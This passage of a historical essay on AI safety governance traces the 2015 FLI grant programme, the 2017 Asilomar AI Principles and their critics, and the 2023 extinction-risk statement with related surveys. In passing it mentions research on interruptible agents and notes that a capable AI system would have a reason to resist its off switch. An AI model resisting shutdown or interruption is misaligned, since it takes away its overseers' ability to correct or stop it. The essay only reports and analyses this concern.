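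Others associated the subject with killer robots in films. When the institute announced its grants in the week a new Terminator film opened, Tegmark said that scenario "distracts from the real issues". One funder worried that attention to AI risk might lead to counterproductive regulation, but it gave the money because it expected the research to make bad regulation less likely.

### The money

On 15 January, four days after the letter appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015) announced Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute. Musk said the letter had moved him. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". But he had spoken at the meeting, signed the letter and was already an adviser to the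 Cambridge centre, so he probably needed little persuading, though the letter gave him an occasion to donate and a list of respected researchers to cite.

The Future of Life Institute put $6 million of the $10 million into a first grant competition and kept the rest for later. Its call for proposals, reproduced in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, repeated the document's four computer science headings almost word for word and excluded work aimed at making AI more capable. About 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then linked to the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the advisers who read applications for Open Philanthropy.

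On 1 July the institute announced 37 grants. It has given their total both as $7.1 million and as $6.5 million, and the amounts on its published list add up to about $6.7 million. Half were for $125,000 or less. These seven give an idea of the range:

| Lead researcher | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Machines whose goals match human values | $342,727 |
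| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests | $250,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Systems that notice when a situation is unfamiliar | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control over autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted | $50,000 |

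At least thirteen of the 37 lead researchers appear in the group photograph from the meeting, and they received about half the grant money. Three of them had served on the meeting's organising committee. The Cambridge centre that helped to organise the meeting shared the largest grant (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and some overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field, but much of the funding went to people who already cared about the problem.

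The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists 43 peer-reviewed papers by grant recipients, although a few are working papers or technical reports. The institute counted another 33 papers in 2017. Some addressed the long-term questions directly. "Safely Interruptible Agents", by one of Bostrom's colleagues and a DeepMind researcher, describes how to stop a learning system from taking human interruptions into account when it decides what to do. In "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", from Russell's group, a person and a machine work together to uncover what the person wants. A MIRI team found a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

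Other papers look like work the recipients might have done anyway. One is about hash functions, and another is about private data in a standard learning problem. Russell's group also published a method that lets a planning program look further ahead, work that is hard to distinguish from making AI more capable.

### How much credit does the meeting deserve?

AI safety research grew quickly after 2014. In *The AI Safety Landscape*, a December 2016 post on an investor's blog, Peter (2016) recalled that two and a half years earlier Yudkowsky could complain, with some justification, that almost nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risks from AI. By 2016, a MIRI talk was hard to tell apart from one by a mainstream researcher. Peter thought Bostrom's book had set off much of the change. AI Impacts' guest post *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) also dates the rapid growth from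 the book's publication.

We can't use dates to separate the effects of the book and the meeting, because the meeting came only about six months later. The two were also connected, since Russell and colleagues cite the book repeatedly, and its author spoke in Puerto Rico and won the largest grant. I think neither deserves sole credit. The book probably did more to persuade people that there was a problem, while the meeting probably did more to get academics paid to work on it.

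There is good evidence that the 2015 research agenda influenced later work. Grant money followed the letter within days, and the call for proposals borrowed the agenda's wording. Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, said his grant would "launch work" on situations that a system's designers had not anticipated, and he made robust AI the subject of his presidential address in February 2016. But the institute that published the agenda also ran the grant competition, and Dewey, who co-wrote the agenda, helped to administer it. In 1975 the scientists had to persuade a separate body, the NIH, whose rules also bound unwilling researchers. The AI researchers who took up the 2015 agenda did so voluntarily, and the institute paid them for the work.

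In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the funder, Open Philanthropy, thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would. It also noticed that the winning projects included little on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. Several strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were too small to justify the effort.

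Other funding soon followed. Open Philanthropy made AI risk one of its priorities in March 2015, and companies began to employ their own safety researchers. In 2017 the institute spent about $1.2 million on its AI grants, while a rough estimate put spending across the field at about $9 million. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with backing from governments, charities and companies including Anthropic. The project has raised £27 million and made 60 grants in its first round.

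## Who wrote the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, and what do they ask?

Eighteen months after announcing its first grants, the Future of Life Institute invited the winners to Asilomar to report on their work. A larger conference immediately followed their workshop, from 5 to 8 January 2017, and its participants settled the wording of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The principles cover subjects from personal data to superintelligence, a much wider range than the 1975 recommendations, but few are specific enough for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them.

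### The meeting

Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, names more than 150 attendees, about as many as in 1975. (Two critics of the principles, Blue and Hogan (2024), give a figure of over 1,000 in *Getting democracy wrong*, which is almost certainly a slip.) The attendees included Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, the founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Elon Musk, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI. Many of the people who would later run the frontier developers therefore attended.

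The programme opened with economics, turned to human-level AI and superintelligence on Saturday, and ended with law, policy and ethics. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an account by a blogger who attended, describes this arrangement as clever cover. Researchers could tell their friends they were going to hear about unemployment and weapons, and then end up listening to Musk on superintelligence. One of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker mentioned a young researcher who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

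The blogger thought the conference had convinced participants that they all valued safety research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He sympathized with the cause and meant this partly as praise, but it is still a good reason to look closely at what the participants agreed to.

### From a long list to 23 principles

The organisers wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision. By their own account, in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they began by reading reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and listing the many opinions on how to manage it. They looked for overlaps, reduced the list to a set of draft principles, and asked the people they had invited for improvements and additions. They revised the draft heavily in response, and small groups discussed it at the conference.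 These groups added several principles, reworded others, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported.

At the blogger's table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the moral idea behind each draft principle and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answer. Other tables "did everything short of come to blows", according to the blogger's girlfriend, who was at one of them. The blogger found this hilarious because he considered most of the drafts "generic platitudes".

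The AI researchers had commented on drafts beforehand and could judge each principle separately in a survey, which in this respect was a better procedure than the hurried show of hands in 1975. The 90% figure therefore probably reflects their opinion accurately, though a principle such as that AI should benefit as many people as possible is easy to agree with.

But a 90% threshold also gives a small minority a veto. If about 155 people voted, sixteen could block a principle. Conn's programme lists about twenty speakers who worked for or ran technology companies, so they could have blocked any principle by voting together. There is no evidence that they did. Still, anyone drafting a principle had a reason to avoid wording that would burden Google or OpenAI.

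The organisers did not list the failed drafts in their account, and they asked participants not to report who had said what. The final text contains a few hints of compromise. AI systems should be safe "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", which leaves the developer to decide what is feasible. The principle on capability caution states that there is "no consensus" on how powerful AI could become, and asks only that people avoid strong assumptions about its upper limits.

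The principle on weapons is the clearest sign of dilution. The institute's open letter of July 2015 had called for a ban. The 2017 principle reads, in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", and a country could build such weapons without entering an arms race. A stronger version may have failed in the survey, or the organisers may never have proposed one.

### What the text requires

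The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) sorts its 23 principles into three groups. Five concern research: its goal, funding, links with policymakers and culture, and avoiding races between developers. Thirteen come under "ethics and values" and cover matters such as safety, privacy, human control and shared benefits. The last five deal with "longer-term issues", meaning AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2017.

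Most of the 23 principles describe what AI systems or their effects should be like, without naming who must ensure this. Race avoidance is the only principle addressed directly to developers. The principle on AI in court decisions is the only one that mentions someone to check the system, "a competent human authority" who can audit its explanation. The table lists five of the principles most relevant to catastrophic risk alongside one entry from the 1975 containment scheme.

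| Principle or rule | What it requires | Who must act | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race avoidance | Cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety standards | "Teams developing AI systems" | Not stated | Nobody |
| AI arms race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody |
| Risks | Planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody |
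| Recursive self-improvement | "Strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody |
| Common good | Superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ideals and for all humanity | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody |
| 1975: copying DNA from most animal viruses in bacteria | A moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host and vector | The researcher | Before the experiment starts | From 1976, the university's biosafety committee and the NIH |

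The race avoidance principle addresses a real collective action problem. As the Slate Star Codex post explains, two teams equally close to superintelligence would probably both skip the safety tests if finishing first brought a big enough advantage. Asking them to cooperate doesn't remove that advantage, whereas the NIH could withhold grants from researchers who cut corners. The principle also requires safety standards to follow, and as Gizmodo Australia noted at the time, AI research had no formal ones.

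The principle on catastrophic risk is the closest to the 1975 scheme. Planning and mitigation for risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact", much as containment had to match the estimated risk. But the AI principle has no counterpart to the biologists' four levels, so the effort required depends on the reader's own estimate of the risk. If one signer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million, their estimates of its expected impact differ by a factor of 100,000. Both can sign in good faith, though the second may see no need to act.

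The principle on recursive self-improvement requires strict measures for systems "designed to" improve or replicate themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in quality or quantity. It is unclear whether this covers a company that uses one model to help build the next, since the company could argue that it designed neither model to improve itself. The text also gives no examples of strict measures, whereas the 1975 statement specified which experiments needed an airlock.

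The common good principle would rule out superintelligence built for the benefit of "one state or organization". But any developer could claim to be working for humanity, and the text offers no way to test that claim or to decide whose ideals are widely shared. The Future of Life Institute was more definite in 2025, when it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this would be safe, and strong public support.

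The 1975 statement was not binding by itself either, but it contained a commitment that the NIH could turn into a rule for everyone it funded. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a blog post on the language of the biology conferences, describes the statement as a "commissive", a form of words by which speakers commit themselves to do something. A request that other people act contains no such commitment for a regulator to adopt. Most of the AI principles are not even requests, because they don't specify who should act.

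Specific rules can also contain specific mistakes. Sydney Brenner later mocked the NIH guidelines in a passage that one of the blog's readers quoted. The guidelines required stricter containment for DNA from more dangerous organisms, so by their logic, he wrote, lion DNA would need stricter containment than cat DNA. Biologists could mock the rules this way, and get them changed, because the rules were specific. The principle that AI should be beneficial is so general that it is hard to imagine what evidence would lead anyone to revise it.

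The organisers had an answer to the charge of vagueness. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they called the principles "aspirational goals" and material for "vigorous discussion", and they invited the public to discuss each one online. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-organiser, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the principle on beneficial intelligence in many ways, as long as developers thought about the consequences of their tools.

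Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, argued that norms can shape behaviour without any legal penalty. His example was the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, obeyed anyway because breaking such a strong norm would have serious consequences. But the example counts against the principles, because "corner-cutting" is much harder to recognise than a breach of the landmine ban. Everyone can tell what a landmine is and whether an army has laid one, so other countries know when to object. Lin also noticed that the participants talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but very little about what those values were.

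### Who signed, and who refused

The published counts of signatures differ mainly because they date from different times. CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre that had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, reported more than 1,500 on 31 January 2017. Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution in support of the principles, gives 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, which add up to the 5,720 on the institute's own page. The same page mentions 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, apparently an older count. By 2023, about three in ten signers were AI or robotics researchers.

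The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the futurist Ray Kurzweil of Google, and Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM Research. *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) adds research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI. These were impressive names for a text that openly discusses catastrophic risk and superintelligence, since the 2015 letter had mentioned only "pitfalls". But a research leader's signature does not commit the company, and nothing in the text required these companies to change their plans.

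Some signers agreed with a principle for opposite reasons, so their signatures show that they accepted the wording but little about what they wanted done. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle on capability caution because he thought scientists should not make unjustified assumptions. Yet he said that it "bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming soon and could distract people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville endorsed the same principle because he thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers prepare for the worst case.

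Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety, refused to sign the principles. The organisers had invited him to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar, and on 1 February 2017 he published his reasons in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017). Hibbard objects that the principles call for transparency only when a system has caused harm or helped to decide a court case. He argues that advanced AI will influence people in ways too complex and subtle for them to notice, especially once they talk to it all day. In his view, people can discover this influence only if developers must disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works, and without that rule the public has to trust "technology elites" to settle the principles' ambiguities fairly. He adds that even respectable companies hide misconduct in secret software, as Volkswagen did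 to cheat on emissions tests.

One obvious objection is that disclosure would also help people who want to build dangerous systems. Hibbard replies that algorithms matter less than data and computing power, and that governments could detect a secret project by its use of them. This reply is weaker once a developer has published a finished model, because other people can modify it cheaply. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes such a case. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but a user put them back within a month of publication. This weakens Hibbard's argument for disclosing how systems work more than his argument for disclosing what they are for. The companies at Asilomar would also have had commercial reasons to resist disclosing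 what their systems were for, and Hibbard might well have lost the vote if he had been there.

### Who defines the problem?

Hibbard complained of being left out of a meeting of experts. A more basic objection is that such meetings should not have this role at all. In 1975, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that at Asilomar "no explicit consideration was given to the broader social or ethical implications" (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). Ben Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study the politics of science, have since argued that the scientists who call the first meeting decide what the problem is, for example that a bacterium might escape. They then solve that problem and present the answer to the public and regulators, when it is late to ask whether anyone should do the work or who will profit from it. Hurlbut concludes that the model gets democracy wrong, since people who stand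 to gain from a technology should not be the only ones to shape it. In 2018 he and Jasanoff proposed a global observatory for gene editing that would bring in a wider range of views.

Blue and Hogan apply this argument to the AI principles. They think the conference promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority, and so drew attention away from the harm that AI already does. They also think the conference shut out the public and the groups most likely to suffer that harm, and strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation.

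The charge of longtermism is partly right. Blue and Hogan exaggerate when they describe a conference focused on "doomsday speculations", because only five of the 23 principles deal with the long term and most of the programme was about other things. But the Slate Star Codex post, written by a sympathetic attendee, describes the other sessions as a way of getting people to listen to the one on superintelligence. The principles also never mention discrimination, although researchers had already documented it in automated systems.

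Blue and Hogan say that six leading critics of the industry were absent, but one of them, Meredith Whittaker, is in the group photograph. The other five do not appear on Conn's list. Kate Crawford, whose work Blue and Hogan cite, spoke on a panel about law. Most participants were American or European, and the blogger, worried about an arms race, asked his readers whether they knew any Chinese or Russian AI scientists. Five more critics would hardly have affected a vote of 155 people, but they could have influenced the small groups where participants proposed new principles, and perhaps one of the new principles would have been about discrimination.

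Blue and Hogan's best evidence on industry control is Paul Berg's 2008 advice to scientists from publicly funded institutions. He advised them to work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominated a field "it will simply be too late". By that standard, AI was already a poor candidate for an Asilomar-style conference in 2017, when company staff helped plan the meeting and supplied many of its speakers.

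Aguirre replied that the organisers hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" while relying on the knowledge of the people who build AI. The guest list partly supports him. Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch both spoke, and the blogger shared a car from the airport with a UN chemical weapons inspector. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* page also defends "invite-only conferences" as a way to improve coordination among experts. These are fair arguments for holding the meeting, but they do not show that the people there could speak for everyone else. A principle on sharing AI's benefits with "all of humanity" raises that question more sharply than a rule about laboratory practice does.

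### Narrow questions and broad ones

Berg and Baltimore defended their own conference differently, crediting the agreement to its narrow agenda. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended the original conference, brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar in 2000 with historians, ethicists and officials. In an article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, he reports a consensus that the 1975 meeting had succeeded *only* because the organisers limited the questions to safety.

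Blue and Hogan recount that the participants in 2000 also thought the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, commercial interests had made self-regulation look suspect, and the dispute over genetically modified food had shown that assurances about safety did not settle the public's other concerns. Capron went on to argue that scientists are too self-interested and unrepresentative to make policy on such broad questions, though they can help clarify them.

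In *The role of scientific self-regulation for the control of genome editing*, Gregorowius, Biller-Andorno and Deplazes-Zemp (2017) take a middle position, treating self-regulation and public deliberation as steps that can together lead to regulation. The residents' review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was able to come close to this in the 1970s because the biologists' rules were specific enough for lay people to question.

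The AI organisers set a very broad agenda that included jobs, weapons, privacy, law and the fate of humanity, so they could not use Berg and Baltimore's defence. They kept a high threshold for agreement, and the resulting principles were vague enough for nearly everyone to accept.

The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", issued no joint statement. About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar in February 2025, including artists, social scientists and members of indigenous organisations. The five themes included biological weapons, which the 1975 organisers had excluded, and the use of AI in biology. Over the next three months, groups of participants wrote 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only 10% of attendees. Some are quite specific. One includes a proposal for graded levels of access to the training data for biological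 AI models, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. But a regulator who adopted the proposal could not claim that the whole field had agreed to it, and Making Science Public points out that nobody who signed an entreaty made a commitment.

The argument about legitimacy continued despite the broader guest list. According to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), campaigners, scientists and academics published a statement during the meeting that challenged the democratic standing of any proposals it might produce.

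The newest text to use the Asilomar name suggests that a narrow question helps with AI, as it did in biology. After a conference at the same centre in April 2026, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out seven principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Under these principles, AI systems must not authorise the use of nuclear weapons, civilian and military authorities must be able to audit any system that supports nuclear decisions, and governments should deploy new command systems only when shown to make nuclear use less likely. These principles come much closer than those of 2017 to stating who must do what, and when. But the conference's secretariat adopted the text after discussions among more than 100 experts, and did not say how many of them agreed.

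## What did the 2023 extinction-risk statement achieve?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence with more than 350 signatures. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier, and AI was already in the news almost every day.

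### Why there was no remedy

In the spring of 2023 a White House press secretary laughed when a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. David Krueger (2023), a machine learning professor, answered in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist, that it was not, and asked why more experts weren't speaking up. He later told Canada's parliament that he had initiated the extinction-risk statement. Krueger said that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. A talk on "breaking the taboo" had been well received at Asilomar in 2017, but that meeting was invitation-only.

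The organisers kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about what the danger was and how to prevent it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

A week before the statement, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research, and an international body modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. Fewer people would probably have signed the statement if it had included any of these remedies. Few people from the leading AI companies had signed the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause.

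### Who signed

The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. It then reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed. Staff verified each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). TechNode (2023) counted more than 370 signers a day after publication, and TIME later reported more than 500.

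Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists in the world, signed the statement. So did the heads of the three leading AI developers: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signers included Bill Gates, a member of the US Congress, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons. No leader of Meta had signed when the statement came out.

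All five company employees who helped organise the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The letter from that meeting mentioned only "potential pitfalls", so the wording such people would publicly accept had changed a great deal in eight years.

Three researchers at Chinese institutions had signed by 31 May: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center's list now also includes Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. All four signed as individual academics. Their signatures did not commit a Chinese company or ministry to anything, but they make it harder to describe the fear of extinction as purely Western.

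### Making private worries public

The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A belief is common knowledge when the people who share it also know that the others share it. Suppose a hundred researchers worry about extinction, but each thinks the others would call the worry ridiculous. All of them keep quiet, and each takes the silence as proof. A public list of names can end this silence without changing anyone's opinion about AI. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private.

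Surveys of AI researchers fit this account. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

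*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites an earlier survey, published in 2018, in which the median was also 5%. The questions were not identical, but the typical researcher's estimate seems to have changed little, if at all. This suggests that the statement probably made existing concern visible more than it created new concern.

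More recent figures are hard to find. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey series lists a 2024 round, but its results were still unpublished in October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. Smaller samples can mislead badly. Before the Harvard event, its audience gave a mean of 50.5%, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend.

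### What the signers had agreed to

At least one signer did not think AI threatened human extinction, the part of the statement that made the headlines. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier said so two days after the statement was published. He had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, and that the world could surely spend as much effort on it as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

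Nobody knows how many others signed in the same spirit. The list may have created common knowledge that is partly false, since readers could reasonably take each name as an endorsement of the word "extinction". Asking each signer for a probability of extinction would have prevented this, but it would also have shown how much they disagreed.

The larger drawback of the statement's brevity was that it named no specific actions, so nobody could comply with it or breach it. In 1974 Berg and his colleagues listed the experiments they wanted stopped, so Roy Curtiss could tell which of his plasmids to abandon. A chief executive could sign the 2023 statement and start training a larger model the next day without contradicting it. Even "global priority" is hard to test, because governments prioritize pandemics and nuclear war in very different ways and spend very different amounts on them.

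### Did it distract from present harms?

Many critics objected to the statement's focus on extinction. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* lists the harms they thought more pressing: biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and AI's energy use. In a reply that Schneier quotes with approval, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that most signers probably thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a major scientific advance. If so, they wrote, more urgent risks should get more weight. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

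The Center had answered this objection in advance in its press release, which called for action on the harms that people already feel. Hendrycks said that industry and governments also had to confront the threat from future systems. He added that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns are logically opposed, but experiments are needed to settle whether one crowds out the other in practice.

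Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, some of which would appear true by chance, so the table also shows each result after a statistical correction for this.

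| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

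Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the last three rows. Only one number is negative, and that result did not recur in the third and largest study. Participants in every group of that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

That is good evidence about how members of the public feel just after reading the news. It is weaker evidence about the statement itself, because participants did not read it and the control group had already lived through a year of similar coverage. The critics also worried about more than individual feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects research funding, regulators' attention or the choice of experts. Unlike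 a survey respondent, a minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose which risks to address.

### Did it serve the companies?

Some critics thought the companies had signed for their own benefit. A writer in Undark asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that it is much easier for a company to warn of a hypothetical threat than to deal with the harm its products already do. Others suspected that the companies wanted regulation on favourable terms. Altman had told the US Senate that month that AI needed government intervention, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. Licensing can protect established companies because they can afford the paperwork more easily than newcomers can.

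The statement's origins count against the suspicion that it was a corporate scheme, though that suspicion is reasonable. According to Krueger, an academic initiated the statement, and the text went to Hinton and other prominent researchers before it reached the companies. Hinton had just resigned from Google, and Bengio and Stuart Russell were professors. Meta, which did not sign, also had a commercial interest in how people judged the risk.

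The company heads' motives are harder to judge. Signing required no sacrifice from them, so both a worried executive and a calculating one would have signed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) rejects most versions of the argument that debate about extinction distracts from current harms, but it accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well draw attention away from those harms.

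### Was the risk misjudged?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had signed the 2015 letter but rejected the 2023 statement. He called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Sarah Myers West, who ran the institute, thought much of the talk was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis".

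LeCun gave more specific reasons, which TechSpot reported in June 2023. He thought people were projecting human nature onto machines. He compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when nobody had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets very reliable. He expected AI to advance gradually, perhaps first to the level of a rat, and to run in a data centre with an off switch. He also said that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it".

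The last argument, that developers can decide not to build an unsafe system, is the weakest. They would first have to notice that the system is unsafe, and Krueger told the Canadian parliament that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Even a developer who noticed would face the collective action problem, since its rivals might go ahead. The 2015 research agenda had already addressed the off switch, which a capable system would have a reason to resist. The turbojet comparison is stronger, because it is hard to design safeguards for a machine that does not exist. But turbojet engineers could learn from engines that failed, and the signers feared a failure that nobody would survive to learn from.

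Bengio debated his friend LeCun many times in the following year. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio writes that the dispute is heated because money and political power are at stake.

Experts still disagree about which dangers matter most. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another wrote that the pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. The five-year horizon makes the survey a poor test of opinion on extinction, but the spread of answers suggests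 that it would have been hard to get the same signatures for a statement that specified the danger.

### The public before and after

The nearest thing to a before-and-after test comes from two American polls by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It surveyed 2,444 adults on 14 April 2023 and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, a few days after the statement appeared. Both polls asked how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. The share answering "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent about 52% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

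The polls also asked about extinction, but in different ways. In April, 66% of respondents chose "not at all likely" from a list of phrases. In June, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 15%. This difference doesn't show that opinion changed suddenly, because people asked for a number often give a higher one than their verbal answers suggest, and the most common answer in June was still only about 1%.

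When pollsters showed people the statement, 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up, Rethink Priorities found that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems should come first, while 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. The majority in favour is not evidence that the statement persuaded anyone, because 61% of Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future in an earlier poll cited in the Center's press release.

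No published study seems to separate the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT and the surrounding news. Between the April and June polls, Hinton left Google, the heads of the leading developers met President Biden, and Altman testified to the Senate. Even a large change in opinion could not have been credited to the statement, a single sentence published three days before the second poll. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers ChatGPT as the simpler explanation for both the investment in AI and the rise in concern. A researcher could have isolated the statement's effect by showing it to a random half of a sample, with and without the famous signatories' names, but the closest experiments used headlines.

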